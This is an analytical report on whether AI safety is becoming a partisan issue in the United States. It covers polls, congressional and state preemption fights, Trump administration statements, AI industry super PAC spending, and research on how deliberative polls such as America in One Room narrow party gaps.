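A better explanation is that many voters have no real view on the question, so their answers depend on which options the poll offers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29 percent did not choose a party on AI, more than on any of the other six issues. In the New York Times/Siena poll, only 18 percent did not choose. AP-NORC let people say they trusted both parties equally or neither, and more than half gave one of those answers. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party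 was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither was.

This leaves each party with little to defend. It also means neither clearly faces the kind of deficit in voters' trust that pushed parties to compromise in Jochim's study.

### Slowing down when China might lead

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, at least when the question doesn't mention a rival. This was the main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll in which people preferred slowing development to stopping it. Similarly, 47 percent of people Quinnipiac polled wanted American companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

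In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Support this high limits how partisan the issue can be. If three in ten adults are Republicans, just over half of Republicans would support the standards even if everyone who didn't was a Republican.

People answer differently when reducing the risk could mean losing the lead to another country. In a Politico poll from the same month, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on staying ahead. The comparison with the Quinnipiac poll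 isn't exact, because safety standards are a milder step than a deliberate slowdown.

A party split over AI safety would probably be easiest to create over competition with China. Republican voters already care more about it than Democrats do, and Trump uses it as the reason not to slow down. But in the AI Policy Institute poll, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of some safety proposals, including export controls, national security testing and cybersecurity requirements for developers. Concern about China might lead Republicans to support a rule requiring companies to test whether a model could help a foreign enemy, even though it would reduce their support for a pause.

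Many Republicans and Democrats are also undecided about how AI will affect American competition with China. When Annenberg asked in the spring, about 3 in 10 people in each party were unsure, while fewer than 1 in 10 were unsure about AI's effect on the country as a whole.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. The same 1,007 voters considered both choices over the same two days. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban. When it was no regulation, 63 percent did.

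Agreement was highest when the question mentioned no downside. For example, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." People tend to agree with poll statements, and few would object to an off switch in principle. Near-universal agreement also leaves little room for a party gap. Support was lower, and the gaps somewhat more varied, on questions about who would write the rules and what the rules would require.

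Sponsors can influence results by how they word questions and which findings they emphasize. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards and no regulation, the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which may have made it less appealing. One chart in the report is headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere the report gives 61 percent for government-led standards and 49 percent for coordinating with allies. Navigator has a different interest because it also publishes advice on political messages. It described voters' lack of trust in either party on AI as "a large opportunity." These leanings don't make either sponsor's figures wrong, but a result is more believable when a pollster with no stake in the policy also finds it.

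How pollsters find respondents also matters. The AI Policy Institute and, in December, Navigator used online panels that anyone can volunteer to join. People who fill in web surveys for money may well know more about AI than the average voter. AP-NORC and Annenberg used panels recruited through random sampling, which are less likely to miss people who avoid online surveys.

The biggest reason for caution is that AI is still a minor issue for most people. Only 7 percent of voters in Navigator's December poll placed it among the top five issues for the president and Congress. The figure reached 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. That put AI about level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

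People who have not thought much about a subject often give different answers when asked again. When Annenberg re-interviewed the same people over about four months, many changed their answers, even though the overall share expecting a negative impact hardly moved. The correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for nearby data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

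Because voters hold these opinions loosely, organized discussion could change their minds, but so could party leaders, as happened in the Kyoto debate. Three times as many voters considered AI a priority in October as ten months earlier, so party leaders now have a larger audience for what they say about it.

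## What party leaders, companies and campaign donors are doing with AI

In the fall of 2026, President Donald Trump gave Republican voters a clear cue about AI safety by calling warnings about AI part of a conspiracy. Other Republicans, Democrats and the AI companies often contradicted one another, which should slow partisan sorting.

### Congress, the states and preemption

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the clause and would have opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete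 the clause. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to delete it once it was sure to lose. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not adopt it, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so full preemption still required Congress.

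On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years rather than ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

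The 2016 chemicals law made the same trade of federal regulation for preemption of state law. Democrats find that trade harder to accept on AI, because states they control passed the first two state laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

| State and year | Governor | Legislature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Democratic | Democratic | The governor vetoed a bill requiring safety testing |
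| California, 2025 | Democratic | Democratic | A new law made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York, 2025 | Democratic | Democratic | The RAISE Act set similar requirements |
| Texas, 2025 | Republican | Republican | A new law banned AI built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm |
| Utah, 2026 | Republican | Republican | A bill requiring safety plans stalled after the White House opposed it |

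Five cases chosen for their prominence can't establish a pattern, and the California veto shows that Democratic control does not guarantee a strict law. The Utah bill is the most relevant to partisan sorting. A Republican legislator proposed it, so some Republicans in the state were interested in AI safety, but a Republican White House opposed it.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One of the strictest safety bills, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. The bill explicitly covers loss of control over AI systems.

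### What Trump says about AI

Trump's recent statements began as a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay on September 12, 2026, asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently resigned, warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed with Amodei's concerns.

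The next day, Trump told reporters that the dangers were exaggerated and that unnamed "negative forces" were raising them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" on the technology but stressed the race with China. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that a day later he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a milder version of the same position, opposing a moratorium because of China and wanting companies to take the lead on safety.

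At the United Nations on September 22, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The phrase ties AI safety to an older conservative grievance about international control. Jacobson and colleagues count such ties among the triggers of a party split. Conservative groups organized against climate policy for a similar reason in 1992.

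In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He signed an order making the change on September 29. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY." The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*), but Musk said he would rename his AI unit and Jeff Bezos praised the new name. In late November Trump said the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*).

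The new name may contribute to partisan sorting. If Republicans say "super intelligence" and Democrats say "AI," listeners will be able to tell a person's party from the term they use, before hearing their opinion. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so the new name also blurs the difference between today's products and the systems that worry researchers most. Anyone preparing a neutral briefing for voters of both parties now has to decide what to call the subject.

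Trump has not always dismissed the risks. In mid-October he acknowledged that AI development needed oversight, according to Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). In his September post he also boasted that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some executives who had supported his deregulation agenda complained in June that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Trump's position is therefore closer to keeping presidential power over AI companies than to leaving them alone. A Republican who wants dangerous AI stopped could agree with Trump that the president should have this power, while disagreeing with him about whether the danger is real.

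### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, now helps lead a White House advisory council on science and technology. In September he told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop asking for permission. He added that they would face lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies.

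Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed a law for the leading labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," which means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. That suspicion is reasonable whenever a market leader asks for rules. But Amodei's plan targets the leading labs and would let the government block Anthropic's own training, so it would do more than protect Anthropic from small competitors. Liability has its own limits, since courts assign it after the harm has happened and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

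This is partly a dispute about remedies, of the kind that Campbell and Kay found could make people doubt a problem, but Sacks also questions the problem itself. He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. A claim that warnings are staged leaves much less room for compromise than a preference for liability law, because Congress could combine liability with testing but has no obvious way to satisfy people who think the reason for testing is fake.

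### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration when Amodei wrote the first essay. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts the court cases in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

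The two sides are arguing about who decides how the military uses AI, which has little to do with whether humans could lose control of it. But the dispute set the company most closely identified with AI safety against a Republican president. In a September post, Trump mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel" after the administration had stopped him from doing bad things. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as Anthropic's cause and Anthropic as Trump's enemy, they could turn against both. The 2026 Axios Harris poll found little sign of this.

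### Divisions inside each party

The Republican split is mainly between populists and allies of the technology industry. Hawley, Greene and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon distrust large technology companies and worry about what AI will do to workers and children. Cruz, Sacks and Johnson worry more about losing to China or overregulating a growing industry. The populists showed in the fight over the moratorium that they have significant influence in the party. But their priorities overlap only partly with AI safety. A law that protects children from chatbots could satisfy many of them without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

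Democrats disagree about whether to make AI a target. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Earlier that year Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in his state. Trahan was willing to give up state laws for three years to get federal audits, but many of her colleagues were not.

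In the Illinois primaries in March 2026, the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent millions of dollars on Democrats they expected to regulate them lightly. The candidates they backed often lost, according to Fortune (2026). Many issues probably influenced those primaries, but the results gave ambitious Democrats little reason to think that being friendly to these industries would help them.

### Rival donors with candidates in both parties

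Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, led the industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

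The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic had given it $20 million by March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it go toward elections.

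Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, following the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported friendly candidates of both parties in 2024. The donors' dispute is therefore between two sides of the AI industry that each want allies in both parties. The table lists some of the races on which the networks spent money.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
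| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Public First, $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Texas House seat, Republican primary | Leading the Future's Republican arm, about $747,000 for Chris Gober by late February | Gober won |
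| South Carolina Senate seat, general election | Leading the Future's network, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |

Counts of the New York spending differ. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, more than 40 percent of their combined spending on all primaries. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, puts the spending on Bores's behalf alone at nearly $19 million. Bores had helped write New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of such spending was to send a message to other candidates. But the message was unclear because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

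Both networks did well in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because networks that mostly pick likely winners will have good records whether or not their money matters. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to judge either strategy.

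In the general election the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Since candidates backed by each side of the AI dispute lost, the main cause was probably a good year for Democrats rather than voters' views on AI regulation.

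Campaign money that goes to both parties should slow partisan sorting on AI, because it gives some politicians in each party a reason to keep the industry's goodwill and others a reason to support safeguards. It may also give voters few cues about AI. In one Texas primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted its candidate as a "Trump conservative," according to The Texas Tribune (2026), a label that contains no information about AI policy. But in South Carolina, Andrews used the industry's presence in the race against a Republican and won, and other Democrats are likely to try the same. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

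### Whether opposition to data centers is becoming Democratic

Local fights over data centers usually start with land, water and electricity bills, and they don't follow party lines closely. A photograph published by WYSU (2026) shows protesters at the Utah capitol in May 2026 demonstrating against a proposed data center in that heavily Republican state. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures were likely held in places where people were already angry about a data center, so the national public is surely less one-sided. But Democrats alone would have struggled to produce such consistent results unless nearly all the measures were in Democratic areas.

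Trump has pushed the issue toward a party divide. In September he called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor," and his own party wanted nothing to do with the subject, according to a headline in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*. After the midterms he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor" of super intelligence and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brought (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). But polls from the summer and September found broad opposition among both Republican and Democratic voters.

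Data centers are therefore an early sign that the president's influence has limits, but they are a weaker sign for AI safety because its risks are harder to see. AI safety could also suffer if voters stop distinguishing it from data centers. When Rick Claypool of the progressive group Public Citizen explained the public's anger to Sledge, he mentioned data centers, lost jobs and the possibility that AI might "kill us all" in the same sentence. A Republican who wants jobs from a new data center, or a Democrat who wants to block one, could then take a position on AI safety for unrelated reasons.

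### Has sorting begun from the top?

The politics of AI looks much like the early history of climate change and abortion, when leaders divided before voters. The president has attacked the warnings themselves, the Speaker opposes a moratorium, and NOTUS found members of Congress dividing by party over AI. Democratic states passed the first state laws on catastrophic risk. Lee's research on presidents also supports this comparison. If the comparison holds, Republican and Democratic voters have similar views only because their leaders' cues have not reached them yet.

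The positions of people a Republican voter might trust give some reason to doubt that partisan sorting has begun. Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, agreed with Amodei's concerns. Hawley wants federal testing, and Republican governors defended their states' right to regulate. Democrats have not united behind a safety program that Republicans could react against, and the most prominent calls for a slowdown came from executives rather than Democratic politicians. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans reacted against Democratic cues on climate change, this is an important difference between the two issues.

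Both readings are partly right because they describe different policies. Party leaders are dividing over whether to slow AI down, and Republican leaders can cite the threat from China, an argument their voters already find persuasive. On testing and audits, the main dispute in Congress has been over what happens to state laws, and bills still have sponsors in both parties. Leaders have therefore probably begun to sort by party on slowing AI down, but not, or only weakly, on testing and audits.

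Comparing AI with earlier technology laws also gives a mixed forecast. The AI industry is divided, as chemical manufacturers were over CFCs, leaders in both parties got involved early, and audits cost companies little compared with a slowdown. But AI's electoral value is rising, and Trump has begun to talk about it in ways that tie it to party identity. Those two conditions separated the stem cell bills from the laws that succeeded.

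Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Democrats could not pass a safety law on their own while Trump is president, because it would need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. They might prefer to save the issue for the 2028 campaign, in which case voters would hear opposing messages from the two parties for two years.

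## How a deliberative poll works and what it does to party differences

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of citizens, bring them together to study and debate the survey's subjects at length, and then ask the same questions again. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. By 2023 there had been more than 120 deliberative polls in fifty countries, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform from Helena and The Stanford Deliberative Democracy* (2023).

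The participants in a deliberative poll form a minipublic, a group of citizens whom organizers pick by random or stratified sampling to discuss a public question. The poll's result is the change in their individual answers, and organizers never ask them to agree. Many other minipublics try to agree on joint recommendations, including citizens' juries, which usually have no more than about two dozen members, and citizens' assemblies, which can have more than a hundred and meet over several weekends.

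### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries, 523 registered voters from around the country completed America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion at a hotel in Dallas. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) explains how it worked.

NORC, which also conducts the Associated Press polls on AI, recruited the participants from its randomly sampled national survey panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered essentially the same questionnaires over the same period but received no briefing and did not take part in discussions. Researchers can use the control group to identify changes in answers that have other causes, such as a big news story or answering the same questions twice.

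Before they saw any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and many came from Republican or Democratic presidential candidates. Participants then received a printed briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views had checked the briefing.

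In Dallas, the organizers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. A moderator led each group through the competing arguments and asked for others not in the briefing, without hinting at a personal opinion. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and everyone attended the expert sessions. Groups could send factual disputes to neutral fact checkers. The group discussions and expert sessions lasted 90 minutes each and alternated until Sunday.

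Just before leaving, participants rated the 47 proposals again on a confidential questionnaire. At no point did anyone ask for a show of hands.

### Two predictions

There were good reasons to expect such a weekend to drive Republicans and Democrats further apart. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), and again in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002), that people who discuss an issue as a group tend to come away with a stronger version of the view they already leaned toward.

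Sunstein describes two mechanisms by which discussion can strengthen the view a group already leans toward: a lopsided pool of arguments and social comparison. Suppose a dozen people who mostly lean against a new tax spend an afternoon discussing it. Most of the arguments they hear will be against the tax, so they go home with new reasons for the view they started with. They also compare themselves with each other. Someone who felt firmly opposed to the tax may find that half the room is just as firm, and take a stronger position as a result.

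Psychologists have found that partisans look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept the ones they like without much scrutiny. If that happened in Dallas, Republicans and Democrats could have sat through the same balanced session and each left more convinced that they had been right.

Fishkin and the other organizers expected the opposite. They relied on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning toward the conclusion people want and reasoning toward an accurate one. Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think those judgments will matter. Participants in a deliberative poll have to give reasons to a dozen strangers, some from the other party. Each person's opinion also counts for far more in a group of 13 than in an electorate of millions, which weakens the "rational ignorance" that leads people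 to adopt a party's opinions as their own.

The organizers also designed the event to weaken Sunstein's two mechanisms. Balanced briefings and opposing experts even out the arguments participants hear, while the confidential questionnaire reduces the pressure to agree with the group. Balance alone might leave everyone where they started, so the prediction that the parties would move closer also depends on the organizers' belief that most partisans had formed their views after hearing mainly one side. If they were right, most of the arguments new to each partisan would come from the other party, and new arguments are the ones that can change people's minds.

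### What happened to the party gap in Dallas

The organizers focused on the proposals that divided the parties most. They called a proposal highly polarized if at least 15 percent of one party chose one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of the other party chose the opposite end, and if most people in each party who took a position were on their party's side of the scale. Of the 47 proposals, 26 met both conditions.

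On 22 of the 26 proposals, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together at the end of the weekend, and on 19 the change was statistically significant. The organizers also compared the participants' change with the control group's, and 20 of the 26 results were significant. The table shows average scores on eight of the proposals. The party gap is the difference between the two parties' averages on the 0 to 10 scale.

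| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Party gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal status | 7.90 → 5.32 | 3.30 → 2.44 | 4.60 → 2.88 |
| Keep protections for immigrants who arrived as children (DACA) | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
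| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.70 → 4.54 | 8.90 → 9.06 | 5.20 → 4.52 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.52 → 5.72 | 1.87 → 1.84 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

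Before the weekend, 65 percent of Republicans wanted to admit fewer refugees, and afterward 34 percent did. Democrats also became more favorable to refugees, with the share opposed to cutting admissions rising from 58 to 75 percent. The gap between the parties narrowed because Republicans moved 2.33 points on the scale, while Democrats moved only 0.91 points in the same direction.

Democrats moved toward the Republican position on the newborn bonds, which supporters called "baby bonds." A Democratic presidential candidate had made the bonds a central promise, but Democratic support fell from 62 percent to 21 percent over the weekend. Republican support also fell, from 15 percent to 5 percent, so the party gap shrank from 47 points to 16. On several economic proposals, Democrats worried about the national debt or about imposing one national rule on places with very different costs of living.

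The weekend made large disagreements smaller but didn't end most of them. On most of the eight proposals the parties were still more than 2.3 points apart at the end, and on the Paris agreement they were 4.5 points apart. There were exceptions, such as the proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific that excluded China. Republican support for rejoining rose from 23 to 62 percent, which put majorities of both parties in favor.

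The people with the strongest opinions also moderated. Among those who had started at 0 or 10, the two parties' averages moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this shift is expected, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the control group's extreme members faced the same limit, and the difference between the two groups was still significant on all 26 proposals. Republicans who had rated the proposal to cut refugee numbers a 10 averaged 6.49 afterward.

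Affective polarization also fell. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while ratings of people's own party barely changed and the control group's ratings stayed the same. Among attendees, one weekend reversed roughly three-quarters of the growth in affective polarization that Iyengar and colleagues reported for 1978 to 2016. Participants with the most extreme policy views warmed the most. Meeting opponents in person may explain the warming better than the arguments do.

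### Does this refute Sunstein?

A shrinking party gap doesn't by itself contradict the law of group polarization, because the law is about which way a whole group moves. If the Dallas participants had been half Republicans and half Democrats, with no independents, their average score on DACA would have started at about 6.7 and ended at about 7.7. The group as a whole would have started in favor of keeping the program and ended more in favor, as Sunstein would predict, even though the parties moved closer together. By the same rough calculation, the average on refugee admissions would have started just above the midpoint and ended well below it, which the law does not predict.

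A proper test has to follow each small group. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) did this for 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue across 21 deliberative polls. They found no routine movement toward the nearer extreme. Fishkin was one of the researchers, so work by other teams is especially useful. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee used the random assignment of people to discussion groups on federal taxes and spending to measure how a group's makeup changed its members' views. Their results were also inconsistent with Sunstein's law.

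Sunstein (2000) had already largely accepted this point in a Yale Law Journal footnote, writing that Fishkin's groups do not polarize, "at least not systematically." He attributed this to their distinctive setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue. The two scholars agree that ordinary talk among like-minded people can make them more extreme, and that balanced materials can prevent this.

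Deliberation without those safeguards has a much more mixed record. A 2023 review of eighty papers found that roughly half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease. Organizers of a town hall or an online forum about AI should not expect Dallas's results just because people from both parties attend. It is harder to say which safeguards matter most, because the main experiments in Dallas and afterward compared people who went through the whole process with people who went through none of it. Discussion seems to be essential, since when researchers have separated the parts of a deliberative poll, people who only received information changed their views little or not at all.

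### Climate in 2021 and election rules in 2023

The second America in One Room poll covered climate and energy, on which the parties had been far apart for more than a decade. In August and September 2021, 962 people discussed the subject by video in 104 small groups moderated by software, and a control group of 661 answered the same surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change.

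Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. By the end, most Republicans supported "serious action to reduce greenhouse gases" and a faster shift to renewable energy, though most remained wary of phasing out oil and natural gas by 2050. Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear plants. People who began with the most conservative views on climate policy showed the largest increase in agreement with factual statements about climate change. Outside the poll, education had done little to bring Republicans closer to Democrats on this subject, so the result suggests that how people get information matters, as well as how much they have.

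The climate results are less comparable to the Dallas results than they look. In the climate study, participants' answers to 22 of 27 polarized questions changed significantly relative to the control group, but the Dallas study counted the questions on which the gap between the parties narrowed. The climate study also used a looser definition of "polarized", which required extreme answers on both sides but not the opposing majorities that the Dallas study required. Only nine climate questions met both conditions, and the results for those nine were in the same direction but noisier.

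The third poll, in June 2023, asked nearly 600 voters about 76 proposals for reforming American democracy, some of which the parties already fought over. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support among Republicans for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions rose 23 points, from 35 to 58 percent. Support among all participants rose by almost 17 points, to 67 percent, so the others must have moved less on average. Support for registering to vote online rose from 45 to 65 percent. Ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, also gained a lot of support, but Republicans still favored it much less than other participants did.

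Republicans and Democrats also moved closer in their views of American democracy. Before the discussions, 81 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats were dissatisfied with how democracy was working in the United States. Afterward, the figures were 50 and 54 percent. The way the government worked had not changed in those two days, so the courteous discussion may simply have put people in a better mood about democracy.

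All these figures come from an announcement that compares participants' answers before and after deliberation but leaves out the control group's. This makes the results harder to interpret, because people often change their answers when asked the same question twice. The comparison with the control group is in the detailed tables that accompany the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, along with the briefing materials and a report on methods.

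### Changing sides or moving together

An average can hide very different kinds of change. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion, and the three ratings afterward are 3, 6 and 9. Everyone may have moved up by one point. Or the first person may have gone from 2 to 6, the second from 5 to 3 and the third from 8 to 9, so that the former skeptic now rates the proposal higher than the former moderate does. The average and the spread are the same in both cases.

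Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured this reshuffling in *Beyond Polarization* with a statistic called Kendall's tau. For every pair of people, they checked whether the one who was more supportive before the discussion was still more supportive afterward. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs. If everyone moves up together, tau is 1. If the first two people in the example trade places, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is one-third.

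They applied it to two large online deliberative polls about technology, run with Meta. One had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the other had 1,529 in four countries. Both polls randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group. Opinions reshuffled more among those who deliberated than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

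The difference is consistent but small. In the first poll, the typical tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. This means that about 38 percent of pairs of participants changed order, compared with about 35 percent in the control group. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation, because people answer survey questions inconsistently.

Deliberation also sometimes increased disagreement. The spread of opinion grew on 28 of the 71 questions in the first poll and 4 of the 44 in the second. In the control groups, it grew on only two questions in the first poll and one in the second, because people's answers tend to converge when they take the survey again. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake that convergence for an effect of discussion.

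Goyal and colleagues did not analyze the results by party, and most of their participants were not American, so their study can't show whether Republicans and Democrats swapped positions. It does give a reason not to assume that deliberation produces agreement. A discussion about testing AI models could bring the two parties closer together while leaving the public as a whole more divided, with the new disagreement inside each party. That would still be a success for anyone trying to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

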